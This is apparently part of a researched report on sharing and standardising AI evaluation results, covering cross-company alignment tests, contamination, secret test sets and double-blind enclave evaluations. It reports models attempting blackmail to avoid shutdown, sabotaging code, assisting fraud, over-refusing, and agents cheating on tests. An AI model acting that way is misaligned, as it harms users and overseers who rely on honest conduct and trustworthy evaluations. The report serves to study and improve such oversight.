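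Anthropic relied more on AI agents for testing. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of its report, the agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. One agent also ran 50 investigations of each model, with about 100 turns per investigation.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help with misuse, including drug synthesis and bioweapons. Every model attempted blackmail in some scenarios to avoid being shut down. OpenAI's o3 refused when it shouldn't have in about 4 percent of extreme cases, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4.

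Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score much of the output, which could have biased the results. Most of its tests also gave the models tools in a text format that OpenAI doesn't recommend, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the companies published their findings on 27 August, so customers learned about weaknesses in models that OpenAI was already replacing.

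Because each company ran its own tests, neither had to give the other its test questions, so they shared less of their methods than the kidney consortium's members had promised to. It was still unusual for a company to publish a rival's assessment of its models, including the criticisms.

Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, following a dispute over its terms of use.

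OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a similar exchange in 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*). But they have not published a second round, and no published exchange of this kind includes Google. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The companies were also planning their joint standards body by then, so this work may have been a different kind of cooperation.

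### Tools that anyone can use

A developer can also share its methods by publishing them, without negotiating with any rival. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several examples:

| Release | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | October 2025 | Uses AI agents to create test situations for other models |
| Bloom | December 2025 | Generates tests for whatever behaviour the user chooses |
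| Petri 2.0 | January 2026 | Adds 70 scenarios and makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested |
| AuditBench | March 2026 | Provides 56 models with deliberately hidden behaviours, so that researchers can check whether their methods find them |

AuditBench resembles the kidney consortium's use of well-known poisons. Because Anthropic knows what is wrong with each model, researchers can measure how often a test misses the problem.

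There is little public evidence that rival developers use these tools on their own models, though they may well do so, since anyone can download an open tool without telling its maker. Anthropic does test its rivals' models. For one study, its researchers and outside collaborators wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to choose between competing principles. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. One co-author works at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

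A developer can often test a competitor's released model without the competitor's help, if the terms of service allow it. It needs that help to test an unreleased model, to switch off safeguards, or to see the tests that the competitor has already run.

### What system cards disclose

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These usually give scores and describe each test, sometimes with a few sample responses, but rarely include every question or the full transcripts.

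Even the test setup can be hard to work out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing versions of their models without the usual safety measures. Two others didn't mention doing this, and three had reported no relevant tests. One company allowed 12 attempts at each hacking task but often only one at tasks related to AI research.

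Researchers have proposed a checklist, STREAM, for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to assess recent system cards and argues that more detail would let outside experts suggest better methods. This would be especially useful when a developer has had to test a model quickly before release.

Some details of biological tests could help people build weapons, so publishing everything isn't always sensible. In a 2025 brief, the Forum proposed three levels of disclosure for these tests: public, limited to trusted experts, and private to the developer. Developers could share transcripts with one another under the second level, but the proposal didn't create a place to store them.

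### Looking for an AI placebo arm

The table sorts the main cases by what the companies shared and who received it.

| Case | What they shared | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Money | Outside researchers |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Money to develop it, then the test questions | Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers |
| Forum reports | Methods | The public |
| 2025 Forum agreement | Methods, attack data and information about dangerous capabilities | Forum members |
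| OpenAI and Anthropic exchange | Model access and results, with some methods and sample transcripts | Each other, then the public |
| Petri, Bloom and AuditBench | Methods and test models | The public |
| System cards | Results and some methods | The public |
| Agreements with the US testing centre | Models and test results | The US government |

None of these pools item-level results (records of how each model did on each question) from several frontier developers. There is also no public sign of a shared collection of their test transcripts. The Forum's confidential exchange could contain some, but the Forum has described only jailbreaks, safety protocols and related material. Anthropic's 300,000 scenarios were run on models from four developers, but one research team produced those results, whereas C-Path's database combined records that different companies already had.

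The nearest thing to a placebo arm, a group working without AI, comes from a trial that the Forum helped to fund. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work related to making a virus. It randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, using harmless substitutes for a dangerous virus. Staff from all six Forum members helped with the study's design and operations.

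The internet-only group shows what people can do without AI, so sharing its records would reveal nothing about any company's model. The AI group's results weren't very sensitive either. Participants could switch between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a bad result would not have pointed clearly to one company.

Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The models also date from mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence of what today's models could do.

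If three developers each ran a similar trial, with 75 people using their model and 75 using only the internet, they would need 450 people in total. Sharing one internet-only group would reduce that to 300. Alternatively, they could run all three trials in full and pool the 225 internet-only participants. If about half of all participants succeeded, this would reduce the margin of error in each developer's comparison by about 18 percent. Pooling would work only if the three trials used the same tasks and recruited similar people.

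Hong and colleagues have published their analysis plan and code, but they don't list individual participants' results among the public materials, so another developer can't simply add the study's internet-only group to its own trial. In-depth studies are also often too slow for companies' release schedules, as one of the study's senior authors noted in reflections published by METR (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week trial, and the results came out six months after it ended.

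Computer-based tests are easier to repeat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The study covered eight sets of biology tasks, four of which also had results from experts working without AI. Developers could share human results like these and reuse them for several generations of models, as long as the questions stayed secret and the tasks remained relevant.

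Developers could also pool transcripts from models they no longer sell, much as drug companies gave C-Path records from older trials. An old model's failures are less embarrassing to its developer and less useful to competitors than a current model's. The transcripts would also become harder to replace over time, because outsiders can't test a closed model once its developer has switched it off. But they are more sensitive than the records of trial patients who took a placebo, because they may contain dangerous instructions or reveal a weakness that the developer's current models share.

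Each developer could run its tests on the same open-weight model, used as a common reference, and share every response and score without revealing anything about its own unreleased models. Any difference in their results on the same questions would have to come from chance or from how they ran and scored the test.

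## Why AI evaluation results are hard to pool, and the common formats proposed

Two tests of the same open-weight model on the same questions can give very different scores. Meta's LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the harness, the software that gives the model the questions and scores its answers. Averaging the two scores would give 56.3, which matches neither result.

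### What has to match

An analyst can combine two results if the testers used the same settings, or recorded their settings well enough to adjust for the differences. Most of the settings below come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by nine governments and the European Union.

| Setting | How it can change the score |
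|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Some providers run a compressed copy of a model or limit how much text it can read |
| Safeguards | A model may refuse a task that it could do |
| Prompt wording | The model may misread the task or answer in a form that the scorer rejects |
| Tools and surrounding software | A model that can run code can check its own work |
| Number of attempts | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
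| Token budget | A larger budget lets the model reason for longer (tokens are the pieces of text it reads and writes) |
| Scoring rule | One grader may accept an answer that another rejects |
| Refusals and errors | Testers can count them as failures or leave them out |

How refusals are scored can matter a lot even if a model refuses few questions. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and refuses 10, it scores 40 percent if refusals count as failures and 44 percent if they are excluded.

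The network recommends always scoring answers in the same way but letting the prompts depend on the purpose of the test. Identical settings aren't always fairest, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. A tester who wants to know the most that each model can do may need a different prompt for each.

Even a careful attempt to reproduce an evaluation can give different results. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 public benchmarks and compared their scores with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, the same setup selected different questions because another piece of software had changed the order of the rows in the data. On another, the official records for one model contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but nonzero score.

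### One model, two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories test the same model on the same 100 programming tasks, and each attempt has a 40 percent chance of producing a program that passes every check. Laboratory A allows one attempt per task, so it expects a score of 40 percent. Laboratory B allows three attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them passes. The chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, so Laboratory B expects a score of 78.4 percent.

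Laboratory B also accepts programs with one minor fault, which raises the success rate of a single attempt to 50 percent.

| | One attempt | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | 40.0% (laboratory A) | 78.4% |
| Lenient scoring | 50.0% | 87.5% (laboratory B) |

One laboratory reports 40 percent and the other 87.5 percent, although the model and the tasks are identical. Other ways of combining three attempts would give different results. Under strict scoring, the model would succeed on at least two of the three attempts for 35.2 percent of tasks, and on all three for 6.4 percent.

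These figures assume that every task is equally hard for the model and that the attempts are independent. Real tasks vary in difficulty. If the model has a 70 percent chance on half of them and a 10 percent chance on the rest, a single attempt averages 40 percent, but best of three gives 62.2 percent. If it always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60, best of three also gives 40 percent. When attempts are independent and a single attempt averages 40 percent, best of three can give at most 78.4 percent, so anyone who used the formula to convert laboratory A's result would probably overestimate the best-of-three score.

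Attempts may not be independent either. A model can make the same mistake three times, which lowers the best-of-three score. If it sees an error message after its first attempt, later attempts may be better.

If laboratory B has kept every attempt, it can calculate laboratory A's figure by applying the strict rule to each one and averaging the results. Laboratory A never ran the extra attempts it would need to calculate laboratory B's figure.

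*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares two scores for OpenAI's o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI asked the model to pick one correct answer and reported 59 percent, while SecureBio asked it to find all the correct answers and got 44 percent. The older model o1 also scored 59 percent on OpenAI's version but only 35 percent on SecureBio's, so OpenAI's easier version did not show o3's improvement. OpenAI also used an early, slightly different set of questions, which may explain a little of the gap between its scores and SecureBio's.

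### What item-level records add

An average score can't show which questions a model got right. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95 percent confidence interval for its score runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a second model with a slightly higher score may not be better.

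Suppose the second model gets 90 right. If we had only the totals, the difference could easily be chance. But item-level records might show that the second model answered the same 83 questions correctly as the first, plus seven more. If the models were equally good, the chance of all seven disagreements favouring the same model would be 1.6 percent. The records might instead show 27 disagreements, 17 favouring the second model and 10 favouring the first. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 25 percent of the time, so the evidence that the second model is better would be much weaker.

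Item-level records can also expose bad questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. On some MMLU questions, models that scored well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models, which can indicate a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

OpenEval's creators also examined 1,000 logic puzzles, such as working out which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The puzzles fell into three groups that almost exactly matched the correct answers, with "sheep" in one group, "wolf" in another, and "mouse" or "cat" in the third. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name, not only on its reasoning.

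NIST has used statistical models to estimate the difficulty of individual questions from the results of 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. Its method also measured the uncertainty in the scores more efficiently than simpler methods did.

### How much of the public record is usable

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) pooled about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and checked whether the results included the minimum settings needed to rerun each test. For most tests, these were only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, only 3.5 percent had all the required settings.

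Developers' own reports were the most poorly documented. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both the developer and an outsider, developers supplied on average none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6 percent. Tests of agents were also poorly documented, and none recorded the agent's plan and limits.

Few results could be checked against another source, because only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of the pairs. In 52 percent of the 181 groups of scores that came from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold that Reuel and colleagues had set.

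Results outside the 3.5 percent may still be correct, and someone who only wants a rough comparison could use some of them. Even with the two basic settings, a rerun may not match the original result. The figures also cover only what testers published, much of it in papers and on leaderboards. Developers may have far more complete records in their own files. If so, a consortium could get usable data without asking them to repeat tests.

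### Four formats

The main proposals cover different parts of the problem.

| Format | What it describes | Main contents | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | One run of a test | Model, settings, token use, errors, and the input, output, target and score for each item | In use, with regular software releases |
| Every Eval Ever | Results from any source | Who ran the test, model, settings, scores and, optionally, item-level records | Launched in February and still changing |
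| Croissant | A dataset, such as a set of test questions | Source, licence, files and the fields in each record | In use on major dataset sites |
| STREAM | A written report on chemical or biological tests | 28 criteria, from the number of questions to human comparison scores | Version 1, published in 2025 |

**Inspect** is the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running AI evaluations. It logs every test run, including failed ones. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, testers can later correct a score and record who changed it and why, while the log keeps the original. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that if a log contains enough evidence, testers can also apply a new scoring rule without running the model again. Laboratory B could then apply laboratory A's strict rule to its own saved programs.

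Other organisations also use the format. Transluce's analysis tool Docent can read Inspect logs, according to Transluce's *Inspect*. Generality Labs, a nonprofit that maintains a collection of tests for Inspect, asks people who find a fault in a test to upload logs that show it.

**Every Eval Ever** is a format for combining results from different evaluation software. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the nonprofit EleutherAI, created it. Its converters translate Inspect logs and the output of two other popular harnesses. By May 2026 the coalition's database held more than 200,000 results. Contributors can also post their scores to the model's page on Hugging Face, and developers of the web software Drupal have proposed using the format for their own tests.

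The coalition accepts incomplete records to avoid losing existing results. Batzner and colleagues weighted their 31 source formats equally and found that, on average, only 23 percent of records included the temperature setting. Their paper has authors from Meta and IBM but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

MLCommons released Croissant, a format for describing datasets, in 2024 to let software find and load datasets without custom code for each one. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML provide Croissant descriptions of datasets they host. Croissant can help two laboratories confirm that they are using the same questions, but it doesn't record how a model answered them. The EvalEval Coalition modelled its design process on Croissant's.

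McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere for *STREAM (ChemBio)*. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the paper suggests that the developer show it to an independent body, which can confirm in the report that it has seen it.

When researchers applied STREAM to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one report fully met eight of 23 criteria and partly met another eight. None fully explained how the developer had tried to get the best performance from its model. The developers published all three reports before STREAM existed, so these results don't show whether they have since adopted it. Even a report that met every criterion might contain nothing to pool, because it would need only one sample question and summary scores, not the full set of answers.

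NIST's consortium is also working on documentation templates.

### Whether to fix a standard now

A standard adopted too early could lock in a poor test. If everyone had agreed in early 2025 to use the easier version of the virology test, they would have seen no difference between o1 and o3. ISED warns that rigid reporting rules can discourage better methods or encourage developers to game the rules. NIST said in its request for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

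Delaying a common format also has disadvantages. OpenEval's creators say that testers routinely discard item-level evidence after calculating an average. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the more expensive agent tests. Recording data in a common format from the start is also easier than converting them later, as drug companies found with CDISC's formats.

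A record-keeping standard would avoid much of this conflict, because testers could still change their prompts, tools and scoring. They would have to record at least every attempt, the exact settings and the model's full output. This is close to what the international network already recommends.

Record formats can become outdated as well. Version 0.2.2 of Every Eval Ever is designed for results that each come from one model, so it doesn't suit systems that pass work between several. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* mentions a plan to support such systems later. Numbering the versions lets the coalition add fields without rewriting old records, but those records will still lack any information that nobody saved.

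It is harder to decide how strict a common format should be. Reuel and colleagues would have discarded nearly every result if they had accepted only those with the minimum settings, but contributors have little reason to fill in those settings if the format lets them leave them blank.

### Who could require a format

Regulators have the most obvious power to require a common format, as the FDA did with CDISC's. According to the international network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' model evaluations to be reproducible. EU officials could ask for logs in a particular format as evidence. US agencies could require a particular format when they buy AI systems.

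Developers would have less work if regulators accepted the same records. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single report on the risks of developers' internal AI use that would satisfy the EU code and the California and New York laws. It doesn't cover item-level test results, but regulators could take the same approach to those.

Scientific conferences can also require common formats. In 2025, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required Croissant files with new datasets submitted to its datasets and benchmarks track. Conferences have less influence over companies that publish their results in system cards.

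A government can avoid some of the problem by running the tests itself. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Because NIST uses the same data and scoring for every model, the results should be easy to compare. But the programme is starting with models that handle images as well as text, and it won't make developers' existing results easier to combine.

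The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could require members to keep compatible logs even before they agree to share any. The logs would then be usable if members later agreed to share them.

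## Secret tests, contaminated training data and hazardous content

Compatible logs would make AI developers' results easier to combine, but a complete log also contains the test questions. C-Path shared placebo patients' records with researchers without making the records less useful, because reading about a patient's decline can't change it. But a developer that has the test questions can train its next model on them, by accident or on purpose. The model may then answer from memory, in which case its score no longer shows whether it could solve a similar problem.

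Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. To prevent it, many evaluators use a held-out test set, a collection of questions that they keep secret from developers. This secrecy also makes the test harder for anyone else to check.

### How test questions reach a model

Suppose a test includes the question "A tank holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute. How long until it is a quarter full?" The tank has to lose 180 litres, so the answer is 22.5 minutes.

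The simplest leak is a direct copy, where somebody posts a test question and its answer online and a developer collects the page for training along with billions of others. Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that match a test and delete the matches.

That search will miss a paraphrase, such as a forum post in which a student explains how long it takes to empty three quarters of a 240-litre cistern at 8 litres a minute. It can also miss translations and practice problems that an AI model writes after seeing the test.

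A developer can also tune towards a test without training on any of its questions. It can test several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, but part of that version's lead will be luck. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a frontier developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and published the top scorer. If 27 versions each had a 50 percent chance of answering any question on a 100-question test correctly, and their mistakes were independent, the best would score about 60 percent on average. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, so the gain from luck would usually be smaller.

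An AI agent with internet access may also find the answers during the test. The US testing centre CAISI uses AI models to search test transcripts for cheating. According to NIST, these models get a list of known ways to cheat on each test, with examples, and can flag cases in which cheating led directly to a solution.

### Looking for contamination

A developer can check for contamination by comparing a test with its own training data. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites the Llama 2 report, where Meta found that more than 16 percent of the questions in MMLU, the general knowledge test, were contaminated. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

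One way to detect memorisation is to change the question. If a model gives 22.5 minutes for the 240-litre tank but fails when the tank holds 320 litres, it has probably memorised the answer. Another way is to shuffle the questions, because a model that has memorised a test file should assign a higher probability to the original order than to a shuffled one. If the original order scores higher than all of 99 random shuffles, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. This method needs the probability the model gives each word, which many developers of closed models don't reveal.

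Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Finding no leak is less informative, because the evaluator may have looked for the wrong kind. For instance, a model trained on paraphrased test questions may show no preference for their original wording or order.

### How much it raises scores

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of exact copies of a test in training data by training dozens of small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Each model was trained on a different mixture of otherwise clean text and between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems.

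With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. For the largest model, one copy made up about 0.02 percent of the training text and 100 copies about 2 percent.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero. Making the models choose words more randomly also cut the most contaminated models' scores by a factor of up to 40, since one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. But these models were too small to solve competition problems without memorising them. A larger model might learn some real mathematics from the test questions, which would make the effect of memorisation harder to isolate.

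*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a more capable model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it further on worked solutions. They also trained one version on three copies of six whole tests. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly on its first attempt. AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students.

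| Extra training | Average of six tests | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5 | 21.7 | 34.0 |
| 10,000 clean examples plus the copied tests (13,735 in all) | 53.3 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2 | 60.0 | 37.5 |

Training on the copied tests raised the average score by 10.8 points, more than half the gain from training on 1.2 million clean examples, though there were only about 1 percent as many copied tests. On Minerva Math, the contaminated version scored higher than the version with the most clean training.

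Three copies were enough here, while ten made little difference in the first experiment. This is probably because the three copies came at the end of training and the model could already solve many of the problems. Neither experiment shows how much contamination raises the scores of today's frontier models, which are far larger and whose developers try to remove known tests from their training data.

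### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Keeping a test off the internet doesn't help much if a developer already has a copy. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Leading models scored less than 2 percent. In December, OpenAI said its new model o3 had scored just over 25 percent, according to Fortune (2025).

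It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

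Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the complaint that started the dispute, Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. The agreement was verbal. Besiroglu also said that AI developers benefit from uncontaminated tests. This is true, because a developer that misjudges its model's ability may make bad decisions.

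There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Epoch was still preparing that set when OpenAI announced its score.

Even the finished holdout set could only partly answer the question. A model with a true success rate of 25 percent would usually score between 13 and 37 percent on 50 problems. A large drop would therefore suggest memorisation, but a small advantage could easily go undetected. OpenAI would also receive the text of the holdout problems without the solutions, so it could still learn what kinds of problem to practise.

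The dispute shows that a rule against publishing the questions is too narrow. The contract should also state who can see them, whether anyone may use them to choose between versions of a model, and who discloses the funding. Unequal access would be especially damaging to a consortium of rivals. OpenAI could study the problems while its competitors could not, and it still had exclusive access to part of the test in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

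### Tests that could help an attacker

Evaluators also have reason to hide chemical, biological and cyber tests because the material could help someone do harm. Difficult biology questions with an answer key could teach someone to solve practical problems in making a weapon. A hacking test may contain a working attack on software that people still use. Transcripts of models' answers can be more dangerous than the questions, because a capable model may produce a better answer than the test writer expected.

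An evaluator can publish an ordinary mathematics test once it has a replacement, but an answer key with hazardous content has to stay secret longer because it is still dangerous after the test is out of date. Publishing the key would also let developers collect it as training data, and a future model might learn the harmful material from it.

Developers write some of these tests, SecureBio controls access to its virology questions, and government centres in the US and UK run others, some in classified settings. An outsider can usually learn the broad subject of a test and the model's score, and sometimes the number of questions and how human experts scored. This is enough information to notice a missing comparison or a weak test setup, but not to find a wrong answer in the answer key. An independent body could check the withheld details, as STREAM suggests, but it would need its own experts.

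The US government has also kept most of its framework for testing frontier models secret. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August 2026 but hadn't published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages in September but blacked out nearly everything of substance. The government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

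Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists a seven-page framework among the withheld documents. According to this little-known site, the government withheld the framework under several legal exemptions, including the one for classified information.

Parts of the framework may be sensitive. If it names the exact abilities that trigger a review, a hostile government could learn what US agencies fear most. But the test questions are separate from the rules on who runs the tests, what a developer must hand over and how it can appeal. Protect Democracy's lead counsel told Marcus that secret terms were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". They would also make it hard for a rival developer to know whether the government had tested everyone the same way.

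### Practice sets, fresh questions and outside evaluators

MLCommons draws AILuminate's practice prompts and its hidden official prompts from the same pool, so a chatbot should score about the same on both. If its true rate of unsafe responses is 2 percent, its results on two sets of 12,000 prompts should rarely differ by more than about 0.35 percentage points. A much better result on the practice set suggests that the developer trained on it. This check fails if the official prompts have leaked too.

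Secret test questions can leak during testing. An evaluator who tests a closed model normally sends the questions to its developer's servers. The developer may promise not to store them, but the evaluator can't check, and logged questions can end up in training data by mistake.

Evaluators can keep replacing the questions, as *MMBench-Live* does for tests that combine images and text. This also helps with ageing tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how, as a test gets older, most of its useful information comes from the few questions that are still hard and uncontaminated. But new questions may differ in difficulty. If a model scores 70 percent on last year's edition and 60 percent on this year's, it may have memorised the old one or the new one may be harder. The evaluator can check by running both editions on an older model whose training ended before either appeared. If that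 model also loses 10 points, the new edition is probably harder. New questions are expensive in fields where only a few experts can write them, and in biology each new set is another hazardous document to protect.

A trusted outsider can hold the questions and run the test for everyone, much as C-Path collected evidence from rival drug companies, but it has to be independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of AI testing organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these conditions have large gaps. For example, the check on an evaluator's employment doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers at the company under test. An evaluator owned by a competitor must disclose this, but the conditions don't expressly bar the competitor from controlling it.

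Better rules could close those gaps. Bak-Coleman's point about access is harder to address, since an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. A consortium could reduce that pressure by promising evaluators access to every member's models for several years, whatever they find.

### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions. Its partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute; MLCommons; OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software; and AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either the evaluator had to risk handing over its questions or the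 developer had to risk handing over its weights, which are very expensive to produce and which a thief could use.

The pilot put both in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. Trask and colleagues describe how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. When the enclave starts, it calculates and signs a hash of its software, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Each side sends its material only after checking that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the software it agreed to.

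A test has seven main steps:

1. The developer prepares its model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and scoring code.
2. One of them rents a computer and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both check the signed hash.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
5. Both upload their real material over encrypted connections.
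6. Each reviews the other's code and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should get it.

Code review is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets. The proposed solution lets each side black out the sensitive parts. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only commands from an approved list, none of which can send data out. An evaluator can therefore know, without reading the hidden code, that it can't copy the prompts to Google.

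In an earlier trial in 2024, the UK's AI institute and Anthropic tested the procedure with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset, so nothing secret was at risk. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took less than two hours once the model and data were in the enclave.

The 2026 pilot tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. It encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff judge them. The Singapore institute then used its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither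 the prompts nor the responses.

| Party | What it kept secret | What it could check | What it still had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights and some of its code | The enclave's software and the evaluator's code | The chip makers |
| AVERI and the Singapore institute | The prompts and responses | The enclave's software and part of Google's code | The chip makers, the rest of Google's code, and Google's checking service |

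The pilot mainly showed that the procedure worked with two organisations' real secrets. Trask and colleagues don't report scores or the number of prompts. They also don't compare the results with an ordinary test of the same model, so the pilot can't show whether secrecy changed the score.

The estimate that computing overhead is under 5 percent comes from a 2023 article by the chip maker NVIDIA, not from the pilot. The bigger burden was staff time for legal agreements, code review and coordination. A consortium could spread that work across its members by negotiating one contract and approving one set of software for all of them.

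The protection had important gaps. Google's engineers couldn't remove all the proprietary parts of the code that runs Gemini, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or apply the approved list to all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the enclave's software to confirm its hash, and Google's own service checked the signature.

Google was therefore the developer, the cloud provider and part of the checking process. The scheme assumes that the cloud provider and the chip makers won't conspire against the people using the enclave, which is easier to believe when the cloud provider doesn't also own the model under test. Running the same test on a competitor's cloud, with an independent checking service, would be more convincing. Half of the technical report's 30 authors also worked at Google, though the report describes these weaknesses openly.

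The pilot was also small. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on a single NVIDIA chip, but the largest models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for later work. Tests of agents may be even harder, because an agent often needs websites and other software outside the enclave.

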